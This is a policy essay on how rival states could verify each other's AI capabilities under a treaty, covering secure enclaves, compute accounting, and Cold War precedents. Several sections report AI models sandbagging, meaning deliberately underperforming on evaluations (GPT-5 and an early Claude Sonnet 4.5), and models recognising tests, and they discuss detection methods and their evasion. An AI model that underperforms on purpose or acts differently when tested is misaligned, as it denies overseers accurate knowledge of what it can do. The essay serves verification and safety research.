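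The Open Skies Treaty is a precedent for fixing in advance what a visitor may see. It let members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, carrying only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. Bucknall and colleagues describe how the country being overflown could inspect the aircraft before the flight or insist on supplying its own. States testing AI models could similarly certify one server and one set of programs, and allow inspectors to use nothing else.

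*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes sealing each AI chip and all its memory in a case with a small second processor that controls everything going in or out. If someone tried to open the case, it would erase the secret keys, and could also destroy the chip by blowing thousands of tiny fuses. An attacker would therefore have to break the seal to insert an interposer between the chip and its memory. The design would be public, so Chinese and American engineers could both examine it. Nobody has yet shown that such a case can resist a state, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper resistance against well-resourced attackers among the open research problems.

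For the next few years, the most promising arrangement is probably to run enclaves inside a jointly guarded building. A thief would have to get an interposer past the other side's guards, and the staff could work near the machine without being able to read its contents. Both governments would still have to trust the chips. To guard against doctored ones, they could buy more servers than they need on the open market, pick a few at random for the test and take the others apart. But sampling would not expose a backdoor in every copy of the chip. O'Gara and colleagues note that the firms that design and make advanced AI chips are mostly in the United States and allied countries. If China insisted on using its own chips, American officials would have the same doubts about those.

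## How could the tester know it was given the country's best model?

A signed score from a secure enclave shows that a particular file of weights earned that score. The tester's government would also want to establish the model's identity, meaning whether it is the one that a declared training run produced or the one that the other state now uses. It would also want to establish completeness, meaning that the other state has no better, undeclared model. Comparing signed records can largely settle identity, but completeness is much harder to establish because it concerns everything the state didn't submit.

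### Matching the tested model to the one in use

Inspectors can check identity by comparing signed hashes of the model's files. Scher and Thiergart describe comparing them at three stages:

1. **Training.** When a declared training run ends, the chip signs a hash of the finished weights. To confirm that the file came from that run, inspectors repeat parts of the training and compare the results.
2. **Testing.** The enclave signs the hash of the weights and of the code that ran them.
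3. **Deployment.** The servers that run the model for customers or government offices sign hashes of the weights and code they have loaded.

If the hashes match, the model is the same at every stage, and the inspectors can confirm this without seeing the weights. They also need the hash of the code, since a score depends on the harness as well as the model.

A hash can't show how similar two models are, because even a trivial repair changes it completely. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often change a model after giving it to outside evaluators and before releasing it. They suggest a tamper-proof log of changes, which could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. Repeating a computation exactly is also difficult, because chips that add the same numbers in a different order may round them differently. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to control this.

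In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected hash comparison inside enclaves to take one to four years to develop. Work on related tools has since begun. Amodo, a hardware firm with a commercial interest in the field, is building a pilot system that re-runs AI work to check it. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* says verification tools might prove, among other things, that the model a company uses for its own AI research is one that passed certain tests. Lucid Computing, a startup, is letting a government-funded team attack verification equipment and publish the results, including failures.

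If the other state offers its model as an online service, testers can also repeat the test there. If the model solved 70% of the tasks in the enclave but the service solves 90% with the same harness, the state probably submitted a weaker model than the one it sells. If the service also solves 70%, the testers have learned less, because two different models can earn the same score. The operator might also recognise the testers' account and send their questions to the declared model while other customers get a better one. Testers could reduce that risk by buying access through ordinary accounts. They can't make this comparison for a model that has no public service, such as one built for an army.

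### Better models that outsiders hadn't seen

No test of the model a country declares can rule out a stronger undeclared one, because the declared model would get the same score either way.

Companies keep stronger models to themselves, at least for a while. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal system had solved a question about fluid motion that had been open for about 90 years. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*, reports that the model was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release five days earlier. OpenAI had been training the new model since 28 August, according to N+'s *¿En Qué Consiste el Problema del Milenio 'Navier Stokes'?*. A foreign tester who examined Astra, the best model OpenAI offered, on its release day would therefore have missed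 the stronger model OpenAI had internally.

Mathematicians are still checking the result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found a mismatch between the computer-checked proof and the written paper. Hansen still thinks the computer-checked version solves the problem.

On 6 October, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which contained hundreds more results from the model. OpenAI was working to release the model but had given no date, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The releases OpenAI listed between 22 September and 4 November don't include the model.

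Three cases give a rough idea of how long such gaps last:

- OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results from an internal version of Astra, about a month before it released Astra.
- It put the Navier–Stokes model to work on 1 September and still hadn't listed it as a release two months later.
- A model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was still in preparation for release months afterwards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*.

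The true gaps may be longer, since a company can use a model for some time before mentioning it. Even two months is a quarter of the eight-month lag that CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Secrecy is a bigger problem for a treaty than restricted access. Anthropic at first restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, but its existence was public, so a treaty partner could have asked to test it. Outsiders know about the mathematics model only because OpenAI chose to publish its results, and a government laboratory might publish nothing.

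A treaty would also have to define when a state must declare a model, because training produces usable versions before it ends. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal model resolved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training. If the duty to declare began only when the model went on sale, a state could use it for months without breaking the treaty. National rules offer no standard definition that a treaty could use. Kwon and Casper (2026) examined frontier AI rules enacted or proposed in 2025 and found that some cover only models offered to outsiders, while others exempt research without clearly distinguishing it from everyday internal use.

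### What the unverified chip-hours could produce

Training a frontier model takes many chips and a lot of time, so a tester with records of chip use can put an upper limit on how good an undeclared model could be. Baker and colleagues divide the task of tracking chip use into accounting for the use of every known data centre and making sure there are no hidden ones.

Scher and Thiergart call the first part compute accounting. The operator logs what its chips did. Inspectors then repeat some of the logged work in a data centre that both sides trust and check whether the results match. Power meters, or taps on the cables between chips, can help show that the chips did nothing else. Finally, inspectors subtract the verified hours from the hours the chips could have worked.

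Inspectors don't have to repeat everything if the operator can't predict what they will check. The discussion of *a system overview for near term low trust ии compute*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, describes sampling the links between chips at unpredictable times. If a state misreports 5% of its chip-hours, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of hitting at least one false entry. If it misreports 1%, about 300 checks are needed for the same chance. These figures assume that a check always exposes a false entry, which isn't yet true. One participant in the discussion recommends starting with checks on inference, and auditing finished models until checks on training are ready.

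Suppose a state has 100,000 chips, and inspectors have verified 95% of their hours over a year. The chips could have worked 876 million hours in total (100,000 × 8,760), so 43.8 million are unverified. That is the equivalent of 5,000 chips running all year, or all 100,000 running for 18 days. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, then:

43.8 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 6.3 × 10^25 operations

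The importance of the unverified hours depends on how their compute compares with the compute used to train the state's declared model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If our state trained its declared model on all 100,000 of its chips for 90 days (an invented figure), the unverified hours provide about a fifth as much compute. The table shows what the state could do with that compute, using the formula of Ho, Denain and colleagues and the 2025 rate of progress.

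| Use of the unverified hours | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a new model with the same methods | About six months behind the declared model |
| Train a new model with methods that need a fifth of the compute | About level with the declared model |
| Continue training a copy of the declared model | About three weeks ahead of the declared model |
| Run copies of an existing model on eight chips each | 625 copies working all year |

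The six-month gap in the first row could be from four to seven months, because the model families the formula is based on differed in how much they gained from extra compute. Better accounting would widen the gap. If inspectors verified 99% of the hours, a new model trained with the same methods would be about a year behind.

The second row describes a state that keeps its best methods out of its declared model. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a fivefold saving represents about eight months of research, which is a lot to hold back. The third row is harder to prevent, because the hidden model builds on all the compute used to train the declared one. The formula implies only a small overall gain, but training aimed at a single skill, such as hacking, might improve that skill much more. Chip accounting therefore can't rule out a somewhat better hidden model,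 but it can make a far better one unlikely.

A state could use gaps in the accounting to hide computation. During training, chips often repeat calculations to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, an operator reports a run of 10^25 operations when the chips did 1.5 × 10^25. If inspectors accepted, without checking, that repeated calculations explained the difference, a state could hide a second run half the size of the declared one. A state could also exaggerate how slowly its programs run. If a job needs 75 hours and the operator logs 100, the chips have 25 hours free for something else. According to Baker and colleagues, estimating how efficiently a job should run is an open research problem.

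Inspectors could simplify the work by physically limiting some chips. Scher and Thiergart propose groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections to each other but very slow connections to the outside. Such a group can send text to users but can't exchange the large weight updates required for training across many groups. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the code. Advances in distributed training could weaken this limit by reducing the data that groups have to exchange.

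The accounts would not cover hidden chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state might combine sites with around 5,000 chips each for a large training run. In the example above, one such site would double the unaccounted hours. A state might also have trained its best model before the accounting began and kept the weights on a portable drive.

So a treaty based on testing would depend on the chip records that testing was meant to replace. It would need more detailed records than a chip cap does, since inspectors would have to know what the chips did as well as how many there are. The tests would still be useful, because inspectors need the declared model's score to estimate what the unverified chip-hours could produce.

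### Evidence from outside the data centre

Other signs might reveal a model that doesn't show up in the chip records. Powerful AI is worth a lot of money, so Scher and Thiergart expect states to use it widely, and outsiders could roughly infer its ability from the jobs it automates. If a country's software firms suddenly finished projects that its declared model can't complete in repeated trials, its rivals would have reason to ask what the firms were using.

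The tester would have to be careful about inferring a secret model from news of an impressive result, because the news may be garbled and the result may come from experts working patiently with a known model. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, recounts that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge made a breakthrough on related equations on 15 August. By 1 September a garbled version had reached OpenAI, which heard that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems and set its own model to work. The pair, one of whom works for Anthropic, had spent almost a year on the problem with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

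Scher and Thiergart say AI research and cyber operations would be the hardest uses to detect. Both can take place entirely on computers that the state controls. Spies who break into a network try to keep it secret, and AI research may produce nothing visible until the next model appears. The best models can already help with both. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, the first of its public models to get that rating, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI also puts the model in its highest risk category, "critical", for cybersecurity. An undeclared model could therefore be most useful to a state in the two areas where rivals would find its use hardest to detect.

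People who work on a secret project may be better sources than anything it produces. Baker and colleagues consider three ways to learn from them or their communications:

- **Whistleblower programmes** are relatively simple and states could start them soon. Their success depends on how many people are in on the secret, and how loyal they are. Suppose each participant has a 1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 200 people would then have an 87% chance of exposure within the year, but one with 20 people only 18%. A state that picked its staff for loyalty would lower both figures.
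- **Interviews** let international inspectors question staff and look for contradictions. They work only if the staff can't lie convincingly. Better lie detection might help, but governments could abuse it.
- **National intelligence** needs no permission from the other side. It can include spies, intercepted messages and break-ins to computer networks. The drawback is that third parties can't easily check the evidence, and the accuser may be unwilling to reveal where it came from.

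Scher and Thiergart add that a state could steal a rival's model and test it. That would give the best evidence of what the model can do, but the state would then have the model, which enclaves are meant to prevent. Few governments would sign a treaty that relied on such theft.

Human sources and chip records can each reveal some hidden projects that the other would miss. A project small enough to keep secret may still leave chips unaccounted for, and one that falsifies its chip records needs more people to keep the secret. But a small team that continued training a copy of the declared model would need few chips and few people, so it would have the best chance of avoiding detection by either method.

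### Models that improve after the test

A state could submit its best model honestly and have something better a month later without training a new one from scratch.

| Change after the test | Does the weights' hash change? | What might reveal the change |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Yes | A new hash on the deployed model |
| Better tools | No | The hash of the code, if it covers the tools |
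| More running time | No | Chip records, or token counts |

Better tools can make a large difference to a model's score, as Astra's two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games show. Developers also routinely update harnesses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, announced a faster version of the company's Codex harness on the same day as the model. If the tools run on a separate computer, the hashed code may not include them.

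More running time is the hardest change for a tester to allow for. After Astra's ten mathematical results in August, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company had also tried other major problems without success. The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra* reports that he said the company hadn't spent much on each and could "push test-time compute much further". The tokens behind all ten results would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's public prices for a model called Sol.

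The Navier–Stokes effort was much larger. It used about 10,000 agents in parallel, according to Kanchwala. Willison quotes OpenAI's figures of 88 hours and roughly 130 billion output tokens, which would have cost about $6.5 million at Astra's public price. OpenAI attributes the result to a leap in the model's ability, but it also spent far more on running the model, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

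CAISI allows at most one million weighted tokens per task, and the Navier–Stokes agents used at least 130,000 times as many. No tester could afford that for every question in a suite. Testers could instead run a few hard tasks at several budgets, such as one million, ten million and 100 million, and see how quickly the scores rise. Two models that scored about the same at one million tokens might score very differently at a billion if one gained much more from each tenfold increase. Testers could use the chip records to check whether either state had enough chips to run its model for that long.

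## Could a country make its model look weaker or stronger than it is?

Even if inspectors have the right model, its score can mislead them. A model may fail a task because it lacks the skill, because the testers gave it poor tools, or because it underperformed on purpose. A genuine success does show that the model has the skill, so the score is only a lower bound on its ability.

Even honest testers can greatly underestimate a model's capability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws. When a project called Naptime gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when it could try again. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that no test of a model's behaviour can put an upper bound on its capability,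 because nobody has a principled way to tell when testers have drawn out everything it can do.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* is more hopeful. It defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how well particular models will score on a measure of risk in one setting. Barnett and Thiergart also accept that testers could in principle bound what a criminal could do with a model, if they were better than the criminal at getting the most out of it. That condition would rarely hold in a test between states, because the user who matters is the government that built the model, and its engineers know the model far better than a foreign team that has had it for a few weeks.

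A finding of parity depends on the difference between two scores, which is hard to establish when testing shows only the minimum each model can do. If A's model can solve at least 70% of the tasks and B's at least 60%, A could be ahead by up to 40 percentage points or behind by up to 30. If the testers underestimate both models by about the same amount, the errors mostly cancel, but they won't if only one country makes its model hold back.

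### Who gains from a false score

Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging. Whether a state would want to look weaker or stronger depends on what the agreement limits.

| What the agreement limits | State | False impression that would help it |
|---|---|---|
| A ceiling on capability | One near or above the ceiling | Weaker, so that it doesn't have to stop |
| The gap between the two states | The leader | Weaker, so that its lead passes as parity |
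| The gap between the two states | The one behind | Stronger, for status or deterrence, or weaker, if the agreement lets the weaker side catch up |
| The pace of progress | Either | Stronger at the first test and weaker at later ones |

As the last row shows, a state can hide later progress by inflating its first score. Suppose the limit is five points of progress a year. A state whose model has a true score of 50 trains it on leaked questions, and it scores 55 on the first test. A year later, the model's true score is 60, and it scores 60. Inspectors record a gain of five points, which is within the limit, when the true gain was ten.

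A state that fears coercion might want its rival to believe that their models are equally capable. That bluff could backfire, because a leading state that thought the gap had closed might speed up its own development. Bluffing is also harder than sandbagging, because a model can deliberately fail any task but has to produce correct answers in front of the testers to look stronger.

### Can testers spot a model that is holding back?

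*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) describes an exercise in which Britain's AISI tested whether researchers could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. AISI divided the researchers into two teams of three or four people. One team prepared five models, training two of them to underperform on certain tests, and gave all five to the other team. The testers had the models' full weights and scores, and a small model they knew to be honest, for comparison. To win, they had to assign each underperforming model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each honest one no more than 50%, and support every accusation with clear evidence.

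For the first 160 person-hours, the testers could read the models' answers, try different instructions and measure internal activity, but couldn't train the models. For another 80 person-hours, they could also train them. The table shows the probability they assigned to each model holding back.

| Model | Truth | After 160 hours, no training | After 80 more hours, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
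| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Underperforms on a hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

In the first stage, the testers classified only one of the five models correctly. They accused four of sandbagging, though three of those were honest, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was sandbagging. Yew, one of the honest models they accused, was a copy of the small model they already knew to be honest, with extra layers that did nothing. The testers expected a model of its apparent size to do better, so its ordinary mistakes looked suspicious. Treaty inspectors could easily make the same error. If chip records showed that a state had spent 10^26 operations on a mediocre model, the inspectors might suspect sandbagging when the state just had poor methods.

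Most of the testers' methods produced false alarms. They tried many instructions to see whether any would raise a model's score, and even irrelevant ones sometimes helped honest models as much as dishonest ones. An automated tool for reading transcripts flagged Baobab's score of almost exactly 50% on a science test as suspicious. Deception probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity, did point to Cedar. But they also reacted to Baobab's harmless habit of using double negatives, and the testers didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

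Training worked better. The testers took one correct answer written by a stronger model, trained a suspect model on it repeatedly, and measured how far its score rose on the whole test. Cedar's scores jumped, which revealed that it had been underperforming. The team ran out of time before they could do this with the hacking tasks or train Yew at all, so they missed Oak and left Yew at 95%. When Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, Oak's hacking score rose by about 35 points. One correct example of the right kind restored full performance in both underperforming models. Training also raised the scores of some honest models, including Baobab, which gained ten points on the science test, so the testers kept suspecting it.

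With training, the testers classified two of the five models correctly, but neither this total nor the earlier one gives a reliable error rate. One team did all the testing, and Maple counts as correct only because 49% is just under the limit. Taylor and colleagues also think the scoring rules led the testers to exaggerate their confidence. In an easier practice game, the testers caught one of two underperforming models and wrongly flagged none of the others.

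Taylor and colleagues list other limits. Both underperforming models came from the same Llama model, and every test had clear correct answers, unlike open-ended research. Models trained to underperform may also be easier to restore than models that underperform without being trained to. But the set-up is realistic for a treaty in one important way, since they say it represents a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators. A state would have far more people and time than their team of three or four. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues add in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) that a detector that catches a fixed deception can fail once the deceiver adapts to it.

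A multiple-choice score far below chance might suggest that a model is hiding what it knows. Psychologists use the same clue to detect faked memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers will score about as well as chance, so someone who scores far below it probably knows the right answers and is avoiding them. On a test of 500 questions with ten options each, a model that guesses should get about 50 right and would very rarely get fewer than 30.

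In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three small models to underperform and looked for scores below chance. None appeared in 12 combinations of model and subject, and the lowest score was 15.6%, against 10% for guessing. One model began to favour two of the ten answer positions, whether or not they were correct. When Cacioli told the models to pick the least likely answer, two fell below chance, one to as low as 2.4%, so those two were able to avoid correct answers. A larger model might behave differently, but for now a score above chance is not evidence of honesty.

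### Restoring ability without proving deceit

Taylor and colleagues found it easier to remove sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) than to detect it. Detection is harder because testers have to tell a dishonest model from an honest one with untapped ability, while removal only requires them to bring every model up to its full ability.

A parity test may only need to recover hidden ability, without proving that a country hid it. Suppose A's and B's models both score 60, but A's is performing 12 points below its ability. The testers train both models on the same few correct examples and then test them again. An enclave could allow this if both sides approved the training code beforehand. A's model now scores 74 and B's scores 62, so they aren't level if the agreement allows a margin of 5 points. The agreement can specify that the score after training counts, so nobody has to decide whether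 A cheated.

This rule also makes gains by honest models less of a problem. If B's honest model gained ten points from one example, a detector might flag B as a cheat. A parity test would count those ten points as part of the model's capability, since B could easily do the same training itself. But the gains add noise. Oak gained 35 points on the hacking test and had been hiding only 13, so about 22 points went beyond what it had hidden. Two equal models could fail a test with a 5-point margin if the same training raised one's score much more than the other's.

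False alarms could seriously damage an agreement. Suppose one in ten submitted models has been deliberately made to underperform, and a detector flags 90% of those but also 20% of the rest. Among 100 models it would correctly flag nine and wrongly flag 18, so two in three accusations would be false. An accused state would struggle to clear itself, because deliberate failure on a task looks the same as inability. The accuser might have to reveal its detection methods to be believed, which would help real cheats evade them next time. False accusations would also give an excuse to any government that already wanted to leave the agreement, and after several of them, other members might dismiss a true one.

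If the parties only counted restored scores and never accused anyone, a state would risk nothing by trying to cheat at every test. They could instead count restored scores automatically and make formal accusations only when they had other evidence, such as testimony from the developer's staff.

Restoring ability also requires correct examples to train on, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that "we can't train on examples we don't have". For ordinary programming or known security flaws, human experts or the other state's model could write them. But if A's model has learned to find a kind of flaw that nobody outside A knows about, no tester could write an example, so the method works least well for the skills in which one state has the largest lead.

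Taylor and colleagues suggest that testers could use reinforcement learning when they can judge a result without knowing how to reach it. For instance, a program can check whether an attack succeeded, and testers can then reward the model for each success during training. But if the model never succeeds, there is nothing to reward.

Training a model on one subject may also not improve its performance on another. After training on any one of several tests, Cedar improved on most of the others, but Oak's hacking score hardly changed unless the training example was a hacking task. Testers would therefore need examples for every ability the agreement covers, including separate ones for narrow cyber skills and long attacks on networks.

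A newer method changes honest scores less. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, studied attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens in a transformer. They recorded which heads were active together when a model answered honestly and when it underperformed, and found the heads whose links to related heads had weakened most. Switching off a small share of these recovered some of the lost performance in all four models they tried and lowered honest scores by at most 1.25 points. The method requires the full weights. Niyigaba and colleagues also had recordings of each model answering honestly, whereas a foreign tester might see only the underperforming version.

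### When the model holds back by itself

Niyigaba and colleagues distinguish underperformance that developers cause from underperformance that a model initiates. This matters for a treaty because a state that makes its model underperform knows what the model can do and can use the hidden ability. If the model underperforms without being made to, its own government may also be misled. Both governments would then want to find out what the model can do, and accusing the state of cheating would be unfair.

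The hidden ability could still be dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model acting against its developer's wishes might use abilities that no human evaluator had managed to bring out.

Models have underperformed in experiments without being told to. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5, released in August 2025, sometimes sandbagged to avoid having capabilities removed, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal. Goals that the testers put in its instructions strongly influenced its deceptive behaviour, so the finding doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that the organisation tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and found evidence of strategic underperformance. These cases should worry negotiators, because a ceiling on capabilities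 would give a model the same kind of reason to avoid high scores that GPT-5 had. A model with information about the treaty could work out what a high score would lead to.

A model has to recognise a test before it can behave differently on it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can recognise tests. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model several questions about where each transcript came from. They scored the answers from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (the model rated every test as more test-like than every real conversation). The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the closed models, the newest from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than that company's older ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best.

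Small differences between models should be treated with caution. Li and colleagues found that every model they checked rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, and that the choice of transcripts could change the ranking. They measured only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it would think about this unprompted or act on it. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

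Evidence from 2026 is mixed on what models do when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they remark that they are being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. A model that is good at spotting tests is therefore not necessarily good at exploiting them.

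Evaluators have nevertheless become more careful about what they conclude. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* quotes Apollo Research as saying that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that Apollo couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Anthropic found Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than Opus 4.7 or Mythos did, although one measure showed the opposite. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should consider this result alongside the findings on test recognition.

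Most of this evidence concerns whether models behave well, not how capable they are. A model can behave well only because it detects that it is being tested, but detecting a test doesn't let it solve problems beyond its ability. If a model can recognize a capability test, its failures are therefore less reliable evidence, but its genuine successes still count.

Rivals would find it hard to make their tests look like real use. A simulated company network sealed inside an enclave has no customers and no live internet traffic, and tasks with a fixed token budget and a hidden marking script don't look much like office work. If one side's models recognised tests more often and underperformed on them, only that side's score would be too low.

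In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien recommends keeping models' written reasoning readable by humans. In an enclave, a program could search this reasoning for remarks about being tested and report only how often they appeared. Finding many would be a reason to repeat the test in a more realistic form, but finding none would prove little. Taylor and colleagues' models underperformed without mentioning it, and Li and colleagues point out that a model can recognise a test without saying so.

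### How a model could score too high

A success proves ability only if the model worked out the answer. A state that wanted to look stronger could train its model on the test questions. Suppose a model can solve 60% of one kind of task, and its developer has trained it on 30% of the test questions and their answers. If the model reproduces all of those answers and solves 60% of the remaining questions, it scores 30 + 0.6 × 70 = 72%. If scores within 5 points of each other count as level, it would look level with a model whose true score was 70%.

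The usual remedy is a held-out test, with questions no developer has seen. CAISI's held-out software test suggested that DeepSeek's own results had made V4 Pro look closer to the US frontier than it was, but the public and private tests also contained different kinds of task. Testers can avoid that problem by writing one pool of questions, splitting it at random, and publishing only half. The halves should then be about equally hard, so a model with no special advantage on the published questions should score about the same on both. The model in the example would score 72% on the published half and 60% on the other. With 500 questions in each half, that 12-point difference is about four times its standard error, too large to be plausibly due to chance. With 50 in each half, it is only about 1.3 times the standard error, so chance could explain it.

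Two states could make leaks even less useful by having the owner hand over a signed hash of its model's weights before the testers write the questions or choose them at random from a large private store. If the model in the enclave matched the hash, the owner couldn't have trained it on questions written later. Writing several hundred realistic tasks can take months, though, and by then the state may have a better model. Choosing from a private store is faster, but the testers have to keep it secret and retire any question that might have leaked.

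Holding back the test questions doesn't correct for narrow training. A developer that knows the test will involve repairing programs can train its model on thousands of similar repairs. The resulting ability is real, but it may not carry over to other work. Barnett and Thiergart make the general point that a model that gets 60% of a standard set of questions right will probably do about as well on new questions from that set, but real tasks don't come from a standard set. Testers could hold back some kinds of task as well as individual questions, so a state wouldn't know in advance every skill its model would need.

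Cheating during the test can also raise a score, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Li and colleagues note that a model may cheat by using its knowledge that a task is a test, for instance by searching for the answer key. If the model is tested through an online service, the operator could also cheat by passing hard questions to human experts or a better model. Testing the model in an enclave without an outside connection prevents this, but the model could still find an answer that the testers left inside.

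Even the training that restores hidden ability can inflate a score. In one test in the auditing game, the models played noughts and crosses against a program that always replied to the same moves in the same way. After training on a single successful game, most of the models scored close to 100%, because they could repeat the moves from that game. In a treaty test, the training examples would have to come from the same kinds of task as the test, but not from the test itself.

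## Would rival states let each other test their models?

Secure hardware and careful statistics help only if both governments agree to have their models tested. Late in the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union twice agreed to something similar, giving each other the means to measure how their weapons performed, although neither case applies fully to AI.

### Measuring bombs at each other's test sites

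The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 forbade underground nuclear tests larger than 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) attributes this figure more to American politics than to any technical need. The head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. President Nixon offered 100 in Moscow, and his secretary of state raised that to 150 overnight because the defence secretary insisted. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of these limits. The treaty also excused one or two slight, accidental breaches a year, a tolerance that works much like a parity margin.

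For years the two governments argued about whether Soviet tests stayed under the limit. Analysts estimated the size of a test from its seismic waves, with a formula of this form:

M = A + B log q + correction

Here M is the seismic magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B come from earlier tests of known size. The American formula relied on tests in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the signal. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so an explosion of the same size looks bigger there. The error could be large. When analysts applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska, they got 300 kilotons.

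The US government called Soviet violations of the treaty "likely". Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed incorrect charges of cheating to a failure to allow properly for geology. Van der Vink and Paine report that a few Soviet tests seemed to exceed 150 kilotons even with the best correction, but that chance alone could explain all of them. The treaty's remedy was for each side to tell the other the true yields of two tests from each type of site, but this exchange depended on ratification, and the United States did not ratify. The two sides did not exchange the data until June 1988, more than 12 years after the treaty took effect.

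They also disagreed about how to measure better, with Moscow favoring seismic waves and Washington a method called CORRTEX. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reports that they agreed in December 1987 to allow either, on explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons. For CORRTEX, engineers run a cable down a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and electrical pulses sent along the cable measure how fast it shortens. A bigger explosion produces a faster shock wave. *Monitoring yields of underground nuclear tests using hydrodynamic methods* calls this more intrusive than seismic monitoring because foreigners have to work close to the bomb. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet specialists worked near the bomb in Nevada on 17 August, and American specialists did the same in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Two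 years later the US Senate unanimously approved the treaty, with new verification rules.

Nuclear testing had three advantages that AI testing lacks. A bomb can't recognise a test and underperform, and knowing its yield isn't enough to build one. The two sides also had little reason to worry about undeclared tests near the limit, because seismic stations around the world readily detect explosions of that size.

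The purpose of the experiment does carry over to AI models. Both sides measured the same explosions to settle how far to trust each method, not to find out whose bomb was better. Two governments could likewise run their own tests on the same open-weight model and find out why their scores differ before either hands over anything secret.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that American opponents of a nuclear test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in seismic monitoring, and that the main obstacle to tighter limits was that several administrations didn't want them. Better AI tests likewise wouldn't persuade a government that doesn't want limits.

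### Listening to each other's missiles

START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited the number of warheads on long-range missiles and the missiles' throw-weight, roughly the load a missile can deliver. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements of its acceleration, engines and stage separation to the ground. The other side can often pick up these measurements, called telemetry, too.

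SALT II, a 1979 agreement that never entered into force, let the United States and the Soviet Union encrypt telemetry from their missile tests unless this impeded verification. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of encrypting data needed for verification, and Moscow denied breaking the rule. START I replaced the vague SALT II rule with a general ban on encryption, with limited exceptions. It also required each side to hand over recordings after its tests, along with the information needed to interpret them, so neither had to visit the other's test range to get the data.

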